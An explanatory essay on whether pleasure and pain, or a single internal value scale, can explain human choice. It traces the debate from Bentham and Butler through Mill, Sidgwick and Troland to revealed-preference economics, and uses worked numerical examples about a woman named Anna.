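# Can pleasure and pain explain human choice? Accounts of decisions as reward maximisation

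## What a single-currency account claims

Psychological hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain ultimately motivate people. Ethical hedonism is the separate view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham stated both views at the start of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The debate is much older than Bentham, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* lists Plato, Aristotle and Epicurus among the main contributors to it.

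Hedonists often also claim that people compare all their options on one scale. Many economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have kept the single scale but dropped the claim that it measures pleasure.

Anna has a ticket for a concert. An hour before it starts she hears that a friend is ill and alone. She gives the ticket to a neighbour and spends the evening at her friend's bedside.

On a *hedonic account*, Anna went because she thought the visit would leave her with a better balance of pleasure over pain than the concert. Perhaps she looked forward to her friend's company, or expected guilt to spoil the music. Hedonism concerns what people think will be pleasant, so mistaken forecasts are no evidence against it. Anna may have been wrong about the visit, just as people step under a shower they believe is warm and find it scalding. On a weaker version, pleasure and pain supply all of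 Anna's motives but don't always settle what she does, since a weak-willed person can fail to act on a motive.

A *valuation account*, such as the one the philosopher Chandra Sripada defends, leaves out the reference to pleasure. On this account, some process in Anna gave each option a value, and she took the option with the higher value. Affection, habit, a promise and expected pleasure might all contribute to that value, and she need not feel it. *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims* (Spurrett, 2014) gives the example of a conventional chess program, which generates the positions it could reach, gives each a number and selects the best move it has found. The program compares options on a single scale, and the procedure requires no feeling.

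An economist may want neither story. Suppose someone records Anna's choices for a year and finds that they never conflict. The observer can then write down a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to the options she prefers (mathematicians have proved exactly when this is possible). The numbers summarise her choices but don't describe how she made them. She may have followed a fixed list of priorities, with sick friends at the top, without weighing one option against another.

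Bentham's theory is both a hedonic account and a valuation account, but a person can accept one without the other. Anna's brain might compare options on a scale that has little to do with pleasure. Or pleasure and pain might be her only motives, but no single scale ranks all her pleasures and pains, so there is no fact about how much boredom it would be worth enduring to hear a good symphony.

Hedonists can accept that Anna wanted her friend to feel better. Their claim is about her *ultimate desires*, which are desires for something for its own sake. An *instrumental desire* is a desire for something as a means to something else. Anna wants to catch a certain bus only because it stops near her friend's flat, and she would lose interest in it if the route changed. According to the hedonist, she likewise wants to comfort her friend only as a means to her own pleasure or relief. Garson (2016),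 in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, distinguishes the two by whether the desire would survive if the person stopped believing that satisfying it would help satisfy any other desire. An ultimate desire would. The question is then whether Anna would still want her friend comforted if she were sure she would feel no better for it. This is hard to tell by watching her, because comforting a friend and feeling better usually happen together.

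### When pleasure could act

The claim that pleasure guides choice is incomplete unless it specifies when the pleasure occurs. The Harvard psychologist Leonard Troland made this point in a chapter on motivation for Carl Murchison's collection *Psychologies of 1930* (1930). Earlier hedonists, he wrote, had explained action by the pleasure people anticipate or the pleasure they feel at present. Troland explained it entirely by past pleasure.

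Anticipated pleasure is the familiar version. Anna predicts how each evening will feel and picks the better one.

Present pleasure is the pleasure Anna feels while she is deciding. It can be pleasure at a thought, such as when she enjoys imagining her friend's face as she comes through the door. This pleasure can move her to go even if she knows that the visit will be grim. Garson's example is revenge, which a person can enjoy imagining while knowing that carrying it out would probably not be enjoyable. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has built a recent hedonic account on feelings that arise during deliberation.

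Past pleasure works by forming habits. Anna's earlier visits to sick friends went well, which strengthened her tendency to make them, so she goes tonight even though she neither expects nor feels anything pleasant. Troland thought this could explain decisions that are unpleasant at the time and offer no prospect of later pleasure, and gave Joan of Arc as an example.

Troland also gave the idea a mathematical form. Let *a* be how pleasant a person's experience is at a given moment, with negative numbers for unpleasantness. Let *c* be the average conductance of the brain connections then in use, that is, how readily they pass a signal on. Troland's hypothesis was that

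*a* = *k* × d*c*/d*t*,

where *k* is a constant. Experience is pleasant while the connections are strengthening and unpleasant while they are weakening. Adding up the pleasure between a time *t*₀ and a later time *t*₁ gives

*A* = ∫ *a* d*t* = *k* × [*c*(*t*₁) − *c*(*t*₀)].

The net strengthening of the connections behind a response is therefore proportional to the total pleasure that has accompanied it, and stronger connections make the response more likely next time. If five of Anna's visits each added 3 units of pleasure and a sixth took away 5, the total is still 10 units, so her habit of visiting persists.

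Troland had no measurements of conductance to test this with. The equation also leaves it unclear whether pleasure has any effect. In another part of the theory, stimulating certain sense organs, such as those that respond to good food, strengthens the connections by a rule that doesn't include pleasure. Pleasure might then be only a sign that strengthening is happening. Garson, who defends a similar modern view, accepts that it would face a problem if pleasure and the reinforcement of desires turned out to be two effects of one cause.

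Anna's own pleasure is the goal of the visit only in the version where anticipated pleasure explains her choice. If past pleasure merely strengthened her concern for her friends, she can want her friend's comfort for its own sake.

*Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987) quotes a similar-looking list by the economist William Stanley Jevons, but his list is about where pleasures and pains come from. Jevons held that they arise from the memory of past events, the sensation of present ones and the anticipation of future ones. A pleasant memory is a pleasure that someone has now, and Jevons's list leaves open how it affects what they do.

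### Circular explanations and unfalsifiable claims

A hedonist can look for pleasure at three different times, and so can nearly always find some to explain a choice. If Anna's visit was miserable, the hedonist can say that she expected to enjoy it. If she expected misery, the hedonist can say that the thought of going pleased her, or, if it didn't, that she went out of an old habit formed by past pleasure. Critics make two complaints about this flexibility and do not always distinguish them.

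An explanation is *circular* when the only evidence for the cause is the behaviour it is meant to explain. For example, it is circular to say that Anna visited her friend because the visit promised her more pleasure if our only evidence for this is that she went. The explanation would not be circular if we had independent evidence, such as Anna's ratings of both evenings from before she decided.

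A claim is *unfalsifiable* when no possible observation would count against it. This is different from circularity, and a theory can have either fault without the other. "Anna chose the visit because it had more utility" is circular if the utilities are inferred only from her choices. Yet the claim that some utility function fits her choices can be refuted, because it is false if she strictly prefers the concert to the visit, the visit to a night at home, and a night at home to the concert. Conversely, a hedonist might collect good independent reports of pleasure in hundreds of cases, then explain away every contrary report by saying that the person did not notice the pleasure. That theory has evidence beyond the behaviour, but no observation could count against it.

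The philosopher Joel Feinberg suspected egoists of the second fault because they never tell us what unselfish behaviour would look like. Psychological egoism is the broader view that people ultimately seek only their own benefit, and hedonism is the version that equates benefit with pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* offers some replies. Falsifiability is a disputed test of a theory, and a theory that fails it may still be true. Any difficulty in detecting ultimate motives applies equally to those who believe in altruism. Egoists can also say that one ultimate desire unconcerned with the person's own benefit would prove them wrong.

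This last reply is the most important one, but it only describes a fact that would make egoism false. Researchers still need an observation that would reveal that fact. Hedonists can also escape refutation by defining a motive as something that aims at pleasure. This makes their thesis true by definition, and critics can reword their point to say that people are sometimes moved by things other than pleasure.

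### How else could unlike goods be compared?

The main argument for a common currency starts from the fact that people choose between very different things. Anna gave up music for a friend's comfort. On other days she trades sleep for money, or money for a shorter journey. Music and comfort have no obvious unit in common, so according to this argument, she can compare them only by turning both into amounts of some third thing.

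A common currency can place options on an ordinal or a cardinal scale. An *ordinal* scale gives only their order. If Anna ranks the visit above the concert and the concert above a night at home, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 record this, and so do 90, 2 and 1. On a *cardinal* scale, the sizes of the gaps also mean something. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, although the zero point is a convention. Some cardinal scales, such as weight, also have a natural zero, and only on these does it make sense to say that one thing is twice as much as another. An order is enough for picking the best of three evenings, but not for weighing the pleasure of a visit against the discomfort of getting there. A common currency in the full sense shows how much better one option is than another.

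Such a currency is appealing because it reduces how many numbers have to be stored. Suppose Anna trades ten goods and stores a separate exchange rate for each pair. Each good pairs with nine others, so counting each pair once gives 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 rates. If she instead stores one value for each good, she needs only ten numbers, and she can work out any rate by dividing one value by another. An eleventh good would add ten rates but only one value. With a hundred goods, she would need 4,950 rates or 100 values.

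Separate rates can also conflict. Suppose Anna will swap one concert for two dinners, and one dinner for three films, so she should count a concert as worth six films. If she has separately stored a rate of four, a trader could give her four films for her concert. She could then swap three of those films for a dinner, add two of her own films to the one left over to get a second dinner, and swap both dinners for the concert. She would have her concert back but two fewer films. Rates that she calculates from a single list of values cannot conflict in this way.

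So a common scale would be useful, but that does not show that the brain has one. A brain could save effort by storing only the few rates it needs often, or by using rules that make most comparisons unnecessary. People's rates may also be inconsistent, in which case no list of ten values will reproduce them. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Bernard Williams, have argued that certain options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Others give some values absolute priority, so that no amount of a lesser good makes up for losing any of a greater one.

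The saving in numbers can also come from consistency alone, without an inner quantity. If Anna's rates are consistent, the nine rates against hours of sleep, for example, fix the other 36. Sleep, although just one of the ten goods, then serves as the unit, as money does for prices in a shop.

Even if people do compare options on a single inner scale, that scale need not measure pleasure. In *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving*, the psychologist Duncker (1941) credits Immanuel Kant with the sharpest modern statement of the view that it does. Someone who wants money to spend does not care whether the gold came from a mountain or from river sand, and someone who cares only for enjoyment does not ask where the enjoyment comes from. Duncker's imagined hedonist supports this with the example of a small girl who cried because she could not go on a ride and cheered up when she got a piece of candy,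 arguing that the ride and the candy had only pleasure in common. An imagined opponent replies that nobody wants pleasure in the abstract, because whatever people immediately want always has some other content too. The girl's case shows that one treat can replace another, but not why she accepted the replacement. The candy may simply have given her something new to want.

Comparing pleasures also raises the problem that pleasure was supposed to solve, because delight in music and relief from guilt feel quite unlike each other. If Anna can compare these feelings directly, perhaps she can compare the concert and the visit directly too. If she cannot, she needs a further currency for pleasures. Troland's answer was that pleasantness is a single dimension of all experience, running from the most unpleasant through a neutral point to the most pleasant. That would end the regress, but it is a substantial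 claim about feelings and needs its own evidence. Another reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people can be moved by what they *think* is their greatest pleasure even if the idea of a greatest pleasure makes no ultimate sense. This may save hedonism about motives, but it no longer explains how unlike goods become comparable.

### Currencies in behaviour and in the brain

Scientists who write about a common currency often make different claims, which Spurrett sorts by what they try to explain. Some claim that an animal's choices are at least roughly consistent with a single ranking. Others describe the process that produces the choices. Spurrett calls these "ultimate" and "proximal" currencies respectively, though "ultimate" here is unrelated to ultimate desires.

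A currency in the decision process has to meet a stricter standard. The agent must have an organised set of internal states that carry information about the values of options, and its mechanism for selecting actions must use that information. Behaviour can look well judged without this. A giant sea slug eats almost any meat it runs into, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them, because a hormone it releases at that time inhibits the movements of its mouth. An observer could describe the slug as valuing its offspring more than a meal, but nothing inside it compares eggs with food.

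Biologists and psychologists can both use the phrase "common currency" without disagreeing, because they use it to make different claims. John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, who study how natural selection shapes behaviour, wrote in 1986 that their field needs a common currency for the costs and benefits of actions. They meant contributions to fitness, roughly an animal's success in leaving descendants, and the animal need not represent these contributions at all. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, who had studied rats choosing between tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain, made a claim about what happens inside the rat. They wrote in 1996 that for orderly choice the utility of competing resources "must be represented on a single, common dimension".

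Spurrett finds three kinds of argument for an internal currency, all of them contested. The first, used by Shizgal and Conover, is that an internal scale would explain the order in behaviour. The sea slug is a reason for caution about that inference, although a fixed override in one situation is far simpler than a rat's trade-offs between rewards of different sizes. The second is that an animal has many needs but one set of muscles, so competing demands must meet somewhere, and a unified value would be a good way to settle them. But the slug's hormone settles such a conflict without one. The third is that neuroscientists have in effect observed the currency at work in the brain, and the strength of this argument depends on the experiments.

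Economists and behavioural psychologists disagree about what counts as order. Many economists require that preferences never run in a circle, because a trader could exploit someone whose preferences did. Behavioural psychologists look for any formula that predicts behaviour, and a formula that fits well may break the economists' rule. Suppose that a reward's value is its size divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A reward of 50 in ten days is now worth 50 ÷ 11, or about 4.5, and a reward of 80 in twelve days is worth 80 ÷ 13, or about 6.2, so the person prefers the larger one. Ten days later the values are 50 and about 27, and the preference has reversed. The economist would call this person inconsistent, while the psychologist would see order because the same formula predicts both preferences.

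The proposed currencies include fitness, pleasure, reinforcement and several versions of utility. More than one can correctly describe the pattern of an animal's choices, though they often diverge. For example, people have sex with contraceptives, and laboratory animals work for sweeteners that contain no nourishment. Spurrett argues that at most one can be correct about the process that produces choices, since a second complete set of values would explain choices that the first already explained. The brain might instead use one scale for some choices and another for the rest, but then neither would be common to all choices.

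Pleasure could be the single currency only if it matched what people are motivated to do. Spurrett doubts that it does, and cites mountaineers, who go to great lengths for an experience that involves considerable pain. A hedonist can answer that the summit, or the thought of it, is pleasant enough to outweigh the pain of the climb. But this explanation is circular unless there is evidence of that pleasure besides the fact that people climb.

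## Pleasure and pain as the only motives, 1726–1907

Bentham wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that nature has placed people under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". He meant this both as a theory of motives and as a moral standard.

Bentham's moral standard counts everyone's pleasure, so he approves of an action when it adds more to the happiness of the community than it takes away. But he thought each person was motivated by their own pleasure. In a passage that the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick quotes in *Methods of Ethics* (1874, seventh edition 1907), Bentham wrote that people always do what they think at the time will contribute most to their "own greatest happiness". Someone with this motive will serve the public only when it is in their own interest, so a legislator has to make sure that it is, for instance by fining thieves.

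Sidgwick denied that the claim about motives shows what anyone ought to pursue. If Anna cannot help doing whatever she thinks will please her most, there is no point telling her she ought to do it, because a rule must be something she could break. Her pleasures may also depend on her moral judgements. For example, she might expect to enjoy the visit only because she thinks it right to go.

### Bentham's sum

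In the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham explains how to value a pleasure or pain. Taken by itself, a pleasure is worth more to a person the more intense it is, the longer it lasts, the more certain it is and the sooner it comes. Bentham then adds two properties of the act that produces the pleasure or pain. *Fecundity* is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and *purity* is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. A pleasure that ends in a hangover, for example, is impure. The last dimension, *extent*, is the number of people affected, so it doesn't apply when a person is counting only their own feelings.

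To judge an act, Bentham adds up the pleasures and pains it produces, both immediate and later, and subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure. He gives no unit and no formula for combining the dimensions. The figures below for Anna's evening are invented, and multiplying intensity, hours and probability is only one natural way to combine them.

| Feeling | Intensity per hour | Hours | Probability | Value |
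|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert: enjoyment of the music | 6 | 2 | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| Concert: guilt afterwards | −3 | 3 | 0.8 | −7.2 |
| Concert: balance | | | | 3.6 |
| Visit: enjoyment of her friend's company | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Visit: distress at the illness | −3 | 2 | 1 | −6 |
| Visit: satisfaction afterwards | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Visit: balance | | | | 5 |

The guilt makes the concert's pleasure impure, and the later satisfaction makes the visit's pleasure fecund. The sum ignores nearness because everything happens on the same evening. The visit has a balance of 5 and the concert 3.6, so Anna should choose the visit. But if she thought guilt only half as likely, the concert's balance would rise to 7.2 and she should go there instead. Anyone who picked the figures after seeing what she did could give either option the higher balance.

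Calculating the sum for the whole community would mean repeating the process for the friend and for the neighbour who gets the ticket. That sum could be higher for the visit even if Anna's own sum was higher for the concert.

Bentham offered the procedure mainly as a guide for judging acts and laws, and did not expect anyone to follow it in full every time. But he also claimed that people already follow it wherever they see their interests clearly. His example was land, which people value by how long they will hold it, how certain they are to get it and how soon. Bentham admitted that they never consider the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, since that depends on what each owner does with it. This weakens the example, because intensity would most clearly connect the price to a feeling. Buyers who cared about something other than pleasure would also pay more for longer and surer possession.

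Economists later treated pleasure and pain as quantities too. Jevons, in *The theory of political economy*, accepted Bentham's account of how to estimate them, and Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit for them.

### Butler's objection

More than sixty years before Bentham's book appeared, the Anglican clergyman Joseph Butler argued in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726) that pleasure could not be the only thing people want. He separated self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires for things such as food, honour or another person's good. He thought self-love alone could not make anyone happy, because happiness consists in satisfying the particular desires. Without an appetite for food, people would get no pleasure "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone".

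For a friend's success, his argument runs as follows:

1. Anna is pleased when her friend succeeds.
2. She is pleased because she wanted her friend to succeed, and without that desire the success would have left her cold.
3. So her desire for the success came before her pleasure in it.
4. So she wanted something other than her own pleasure.
5. So hedonism is false.

Butler held that ambition and revenge aim at things other than one's own happiness just as much as kindness does. He was not trying to show that people are saintly, since on his view they ruin themselves for revenge as well as for their friends.

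Step 2 does not hold for every pleasure. Sidgwick pointed out that many sights, sounds and smells please people who had no earlier desire for them. Tilley therefore restricts step 2 to some pleasures in *Butler's Stone* (2018), which is all that Butler needs.

The more serious problem is the move from step 4 to step 5. Hedonists can accept step 4, because their claim is only about ultimate desires. The philosopher Elliott Sober (1992) objected that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who reject hedonism on evolutionary grounds, later made the same reply. *Altruism and hedonism* (2021), a university course handout, summarises it. For example, Anna might want her friend to succeed because she expects that the success would please her. The friend succeeds, and Anna is pleased. Her pleasure comes after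 her desire, as Butler said, but her *expectation* of pleasure comes before the desire and explains it.

The Scottish judge Lord Kames had tried to close this gap in 1751. In Tilley's reconstruction, Kames argues that if a good deed will gratify Anna only if she wants to do it, she cannot expect gratification until she has the desire, so the expectation cannot have produced the desire. Tilley rejects this argument. One weakness is that people can foresee desires they do not yet have. Sidgwick's example is a player who does not care about winning before a game starts, but expects to enjoy the contest once the desire to win arises.

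That example is also a problem for hedonists. Suppose Anna decides to take more interest in her friends because she thinks it will make her happier, and it works. Her expectation of pleasure explains why she came to care about them. But if she would go on caring after learning that it did nothing for her happiness, her concern is now an ultimate desire. Sidgwick, following the philosopher Francis Hutcheson, held that benevolence can have a selfish origin and still be a desire to do good to others for their sake.

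Butler's argument therefore does not refute hedonism, but Tilley thinks it still blocks an inference that persuades many people, namely that because people are usually pleased when they get what they want, they must have wanted the pleasure all along. Butler's alternative explanation is that they wanted something else and were pleased to get it.

### Macaulay's charge against James Mill

By the 1820s Bentham's followers were drawing political conclusions from the theory. His friend James Mill argued in an essay on government that people will take what they want from others if they can. He concluded that a king or an aristocracy with unchecked power would plunder its subjects, and that the community could protect itself only by electing representatives who shared its interests.

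The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked Mill's essay in the *Edinburgh Review* in March 1829. His review, which appears in his *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*, parodies Mill's method. Macaulay argues, in Mill's style, that rulers avoid what gives them pain. The people's ill will gives rulers pain, and Mill himself had written that hardly any other pain compares with it. The people feel ill will towards whatever hurts them, so no ruler will ever do anything that hurts the people. Mill's assumptions about pleasure and pain could thus support the opposite of his conclusion.

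Macaulay accepted that "men always act from self-interest" but thought it meant only that "men, if they can, will do as they choose". One man goes without dinner to add a shilling to a hundred thousand pounds, another gets into debt by giving balls, and a third risks his life to save an enemy. If a man's interest is whatever he chooses, all three act from self-interest. But we learn what each man took his interest to be only after he has acted, so the claim doesn't help us predict what he will do. If we narrow "self-interest" to exclude even one motive that people can act on, the claim becomes informative but false. Macaulay said that the same applied to "pain and pleasure" and "happiness". He accused Mill of getting readers to accept the broad meaning, then reasoning as if people desired only what they could get by robbing and oppressing others.

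Butler had made part of this point a century earlier. He wrote that if we call every desire self-love because it belongs to the person who has it, then nobody can act from anything else. But we would still need different words for someone who coolly calculates an advantage and someone who accepts certain ruin to help a friend.

Macaulay's charge is a strong objection to James Mill's essay, but it doesn't refute hedonism. Pleasure in Bentham's sense is a feeling with an intensity and a duration, so the claim that people always pursue it says more than that they do as they choose. To show that this claim is false, Macaulay needed cases of people who were not pursuing pleasure, and his cases are open to dispute. He cited martyrs who exulted in their torments, but exultation sounds like a pleasure. He even said that a man treats his wife generously partly because he enjoys seeing her pleased.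 A stronger objection to hedonism was that its supporters couldn't measure the pleasure someone expected without looking at what that person then did.

James Mill dismissed the review as an attack on reason. John Stuart Mill wrote in his *Autobiography* that he was "not at all satisfied" with his father's response (quoted in Liberty Matters, *Two James Mill Myths, Part II*, 2014). He thought his father should have said that he was arguing for parliamentary reform, not writing a scientific treatise.

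### Is desiring a thing the same as finding it pleasant?

John Stuart Mill needed a hedonic account of desire for his moral theory. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he held that the only possible evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. To prove that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, he therefore had to show that people desire nothing else as an end.

People seem to desire many other things for their own sake, including virtue, music and money, and Mill agreed that they do. He argued that these things have become parts of their happiness. Money in itself is no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People first want it for what it will buy, then come to associate it with those pleasures, until some would rather have it than spend it. Virtue can become part of happiness in the same way. Mill could therefore accept that Anna wants her friend's comfort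 for its own sake, as long as the thought of it pleases her or the thought of its absence pains her.

Mill thought that observing ourselves and other people would show that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact".

Sidgwick found Mill's claim puzzling. If desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for one fact, observation cannot test the claim, because denying it would be a contradiction. He blamed an ambiguity in the word "pleasure". Saying that Anna does "as she pleases" usually means only that she chooses freely. If "pleasant" means whatever attracts the will, people desire what is pleasant by definition, but if pleasure is a kind of feeling, they may or may not always aim at it. Macaulay's complaint about self-interest therefore applies to Mill's claim too.

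Mill also conceded that people with a settled purpose often act with no thought of pleasure, and persist even when the pain of acting outweighs the pleasure. He held that the will starts as a product of desire, including the desire to avoid pain, but that habit can take it over, so that people come to desire a thing only because they will it. He thought his theory survived because the will still originated in desire. The concession means, however, that pleasure and pain explain desires in his theory, but not every choice. If Anna visits sick friends out of habit, pleasure may explain how she acquired the habit, as in Troland's later theory, even if pleasure is not what she wants tonight.

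Sidgwick thought the origins of desires had little bearing on what people want now. Even if infants wanted only pleasure, adults could still want other things. He also saw no evidence that infants wanted only pleasure, since children seemed more impulsive than adults and less inclined to aim at pleasure. Other hedonists suggested that people always pursue pleasure unconsciously. Sidgwick granted that this would be hard to disprove, because getting what one wants normally brings some pleasure. But he thought it at least equally hard to prove, since people could no longer tell by introspection which of an action's results was its aim.

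### Higher and lower pleasures

In an earlier chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He said that one pleasure is of higher quality than another if people who know both well would not give it up for any amount of the other.

A pleasure that no amount of another pleasure could outweigh is hard to fit on Bentham's scale. Suppose an evening of music is worth 10 units to Anna and a sweet is worth 1. If each sweet adds the same amount, eleven sweets are worth more than the music. Making the music worth a million units would only increase the number of sweets needed. If no number of sweets could be enough, either their total value has an upper limit or the two pleasures don't belong on one scale of this kind.

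The total pleasure from sweets could have a ceiling. If the first sweet is worth 1 and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, their total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never reaches 2, so music worth 2 would outweigh any number of sweets. But Anna would then choose the music because it contains more pleasure, and "quality" would add nothing to the explanation. Alternatively, she could compare options by their higher pleasures and use the lower ones only to break ties. This would put her options in order without giving her a common currency in the full sense.

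Sidgwick saw a further problem for hedonism. In *Methods of Ethics*, he defines pleasure as feeling that the person who has it apprehends as desirable or preferable, so it seems contradictory to say that someone thinks a less pleasant feeling preferable to a more pleasant one. He accepted that people may prefer something as "higher" or "nobler", and noted the common view that they often do, but he called such a preference non-hedonistic. So if Anna would choose the music even when expecting less pleasure from it, something other than pleasure is affecting her choice.

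### Wanting pleasure and being pleased by a prospect

In his own case against hedonism, Sidgwick distinguished wanting a pleasure from being pleased at the prospect of getting what one wants. He imagined a man who takes up scientific or socially useful work because his life is dull. The work bores him at first, but he gradually comes to care about its goal, and then the thought of reaching it pleases him. Sidgwick thought it a "palpable mistake" to call this pleasure the object of the man's desire, since the desire is what makes the prospect pleasant.

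He also used differences in behaviour to separate the two kinds of desire. He wrote that hunger is an impulse to eat. A gourmand also desires the pleasure of eating, and may work up an appetite or hold back from eating to prolong the pleasure. Hunger is also not just a wish to escape discomfort, because a person who wants only to be rid of an unpleasant craving can try to suppress it instead of satisfying it.

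Sympathy provides a similar test. The easiest way to stop being distressed by another person's suffering is often to think about something else. Sidgwick observed that people sometimes feel tempted to do this and can tell the temptation apart from their wish to help. If Anna wanted only to stop feeling bad about her friend, going to the concert might have worked better than spending the evening at the bedside.

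Sidgwick also pointed to people who knowingly give up more pleasure than they gain. A hungry man with little self-control may overeat even though he knows the pleasure isn't worth the harm to his health. Some people have given their lives for posthumous fame without believing they would be there to enjoy it. Others sacrifice their happiness for truth, freedom or religion, and he thought they could do so even when they didn't expect enough pleasure in return to make up for it.

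These cases are evidence against Bentham's claim that people always pursue what they believe will be their greatest happiness. They are weaker evidence against a hedonist who explains choice by present pleasure, since the thought of being famous could please someone now. Sidgwick would answer that the thought pleases them because they already want fame, but the hedonist can reply that they want fame because the thought pleases them. Sidgwick relied largely on introspection to decide whether the desire or the pleasure comes first, and Mill had used the same method to reach the opposite conclusion.

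### The paradox of hedonism

People who try too hard to enjoy themselves often fail. Butler noted that too much concern for one's own interest causes needless worry and distracts from pleasures within reach. Sidgwick called this the "fundamental paradox of Hedonism" and wrote that "the impulse towards pleasure, if too predominant, defeats its own aim". A player who keeps checking whether the game is fun never gets fully caught up in it, and scholars enjoy study most when curiosity makes them forget themselves. Sidgwick thought the effect was barely noticeable in passive sensual pleasures.

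The paradox doesn't refute hedonism as a theory of motives. People who try hard to fall asleep can keep themselves awake, but they still want to sleep. Similarly, people could have pleasure as their only ultimate aim and be bad at getting it.

It is also a limited objection to pursuing pleasure as a policy. Sidgwick concluded that this pursuit is "practically self-limiting" but not futile. A sensible hedonist takes up activities they are likely to enjoy, then stops thinking about the enjoyment for a while. Sidgwick saw little difficulty in this, because people constantly become absorbed in a means and forget its end.

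The absorbed player still raises a problem for the theory of motives. If enjoying a game fully requires wanting to win for its own sake, people who enjoy games fully ultimately desire something other than pleasure. A hedonist can reply that people may want something as a means without having its purpose in mind, as when Anna runs for a bus without thinking about why she wants to catch it. But Sidgwick added that people sometimes sacrifice the original end to what was once only a means. If a player keeps struggling to win after the game has become miserable, and expects no pleasure from winning, it is hard to describe victory as a means to pleasure.

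## Value read off from behaviour, 1871–1977

John Stuart Mill and Sidgwick had relied on introspection and reached different conclusions about what people want. Over the next hundred years, many economists and psychologists turned to observable behaviour instead. The economists studied what people buy, and the psychologists studied how often an animal repeats an action. Critics then objected that both groups had defined value by the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

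### From pleasure to purchases

Jevons wrote in 1871 that he had tried to treat economics as a "Calculus of Pleasure and Pain". Five years earlier, he had described how to measure a feeling in principle. On a graph of the feeling's intensity over time, the quantity of feeling is the area under the curve. A pleasure that stays at intensity 4 for three hours amounts to 12 units, and one that fades steadily from 4 to nothing over the same time amounts to 6.

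In *The theory of political economy*, Jevons said that "to maximise pleasure, is the problem of Economics", but found it convenient to turn as soon as possible to the physical objects and actions that cause pleasure and pain. He doubted that anyone could measure the intensity of feelings directly, and proposed to estimate it from its effects, such as what people buy. But using those estimates to explain the same purchases is circular.

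In 1881 Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would continuously record how much pleasure someone was feeling. He never had one, but according to Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*, he thought that advances in "physio-psychology" would make direct measurement possible. With readings from such an instrument, an economist could have checked whether Anna chose the more pleasant option.

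The American economist Irving Fisher thought economists could do without the instrument, and started from the principle that "each man acts as he desires". The economist Alan Sweezy called this circular because we discover people's desires only through their actions. Rothbard, in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), replied that acting on a desire is part of what "action" means, so if Anna acts, we know she acted on some desire and can work out which one from what she did. This reply makes Fisher's principle true by definition, but it doesn't help anyone predict what Anna will do next.

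Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto noticed that the theory of consumer choice didn't need quantities of pleasure. An economist can predict which of several affordable baskets of goods someone will buy by knowing only how that person ranks them. Numbers that record only this ranking are called *ordinal utility*. Suppose Anna prefers three cups of tea to two, and two to one. We can describe her ranking by assigning 10, 16 and 19 to one, two and three cups, or by assigning 10, 20 and 40. In the first list each extra cup adds less than the one before, while in the second it adds more. Jevons had treated the shrinking benefit of each extra unit as a law about feelings, but Anna's ranking cannot show whether the law holds.

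Paul Samuelson pushed this further in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). He argued that once economists stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity, it lost its only merit as an "explanation of human behaviour in other than a circular sense". He made the same criticism of Pareto's successors, who had replaced utility with assumptions about the rates at which people would swap one good for another. He saw no reason to think introspection could reveal these rates if it couldn't reveal utility, and economists seemed to accept the assumptions mainly because they led to plausible predictions about demand. He proposed to start from purchases and assume only that they were consistent.

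### A test of consistency

Under Samuelson's condition, someone who chooses basket A when they could have afforded a different basket, B, never chooses B when they could have afforded A. Economists say the first choice *reveals* a preference for A over B.

Suppose Anna spends £100 a month on dinners and films. The prices change between January and February, and she makes these purchases:

| Month | Price of a dinner | Price of a film | Anna buys | Cost of the other month's basket |
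|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | £20 | £10 | 4 dinners, 2 films | £80 |
| February | £10 | £20 | 2 dinners, 4 films | £80 |

In January she could have bought the February basket and had £20 left over, so her choice reveals that she prefers the January basket. In February she could have bought the January basket with £20 to spare, so her choice then reveals the opposite preference, and the two choices together break the condition.

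If she had instead bought 2 dinners and 6 films in January, and 6 dinners and 2 films in February, each basket would have cost £100 in the month she bought it and £140 in the other month. She could not have afforded the other basket in either month, so these purchases are consistent. But they are weak evidence that she chooses consistently, because she never had a choice between the two baskets.

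With more than two purchases, preferences can also run in a longer circle, from A to B to C and back to A. The general condition therefore rules out every chain of purchases in which Anna could have afforded the next basket when she bought each one, and could have afforded the first with money left over when she bought the last. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that any finite list of purchases meets this condition exactly when some utility function fits the list (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). The function must give more utility to a basket with more of everything, and must rank each purchase at least as high as anything else the buyer could have afforded.

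Half of the proof is easy. Anna's inconsistent purchases would require the January basket to have more utility than the February basket and also less, which no function allows. The surprising half is that consistency is enough. Afriat's method builds a function out of the prices themselves. For Anna's consistent purchases, with *d* dinners and *f* films, one such function is

*U*(*d*, *f*) = the smaller of 20*d* + 10*f* and 10*d* + 20*f*.

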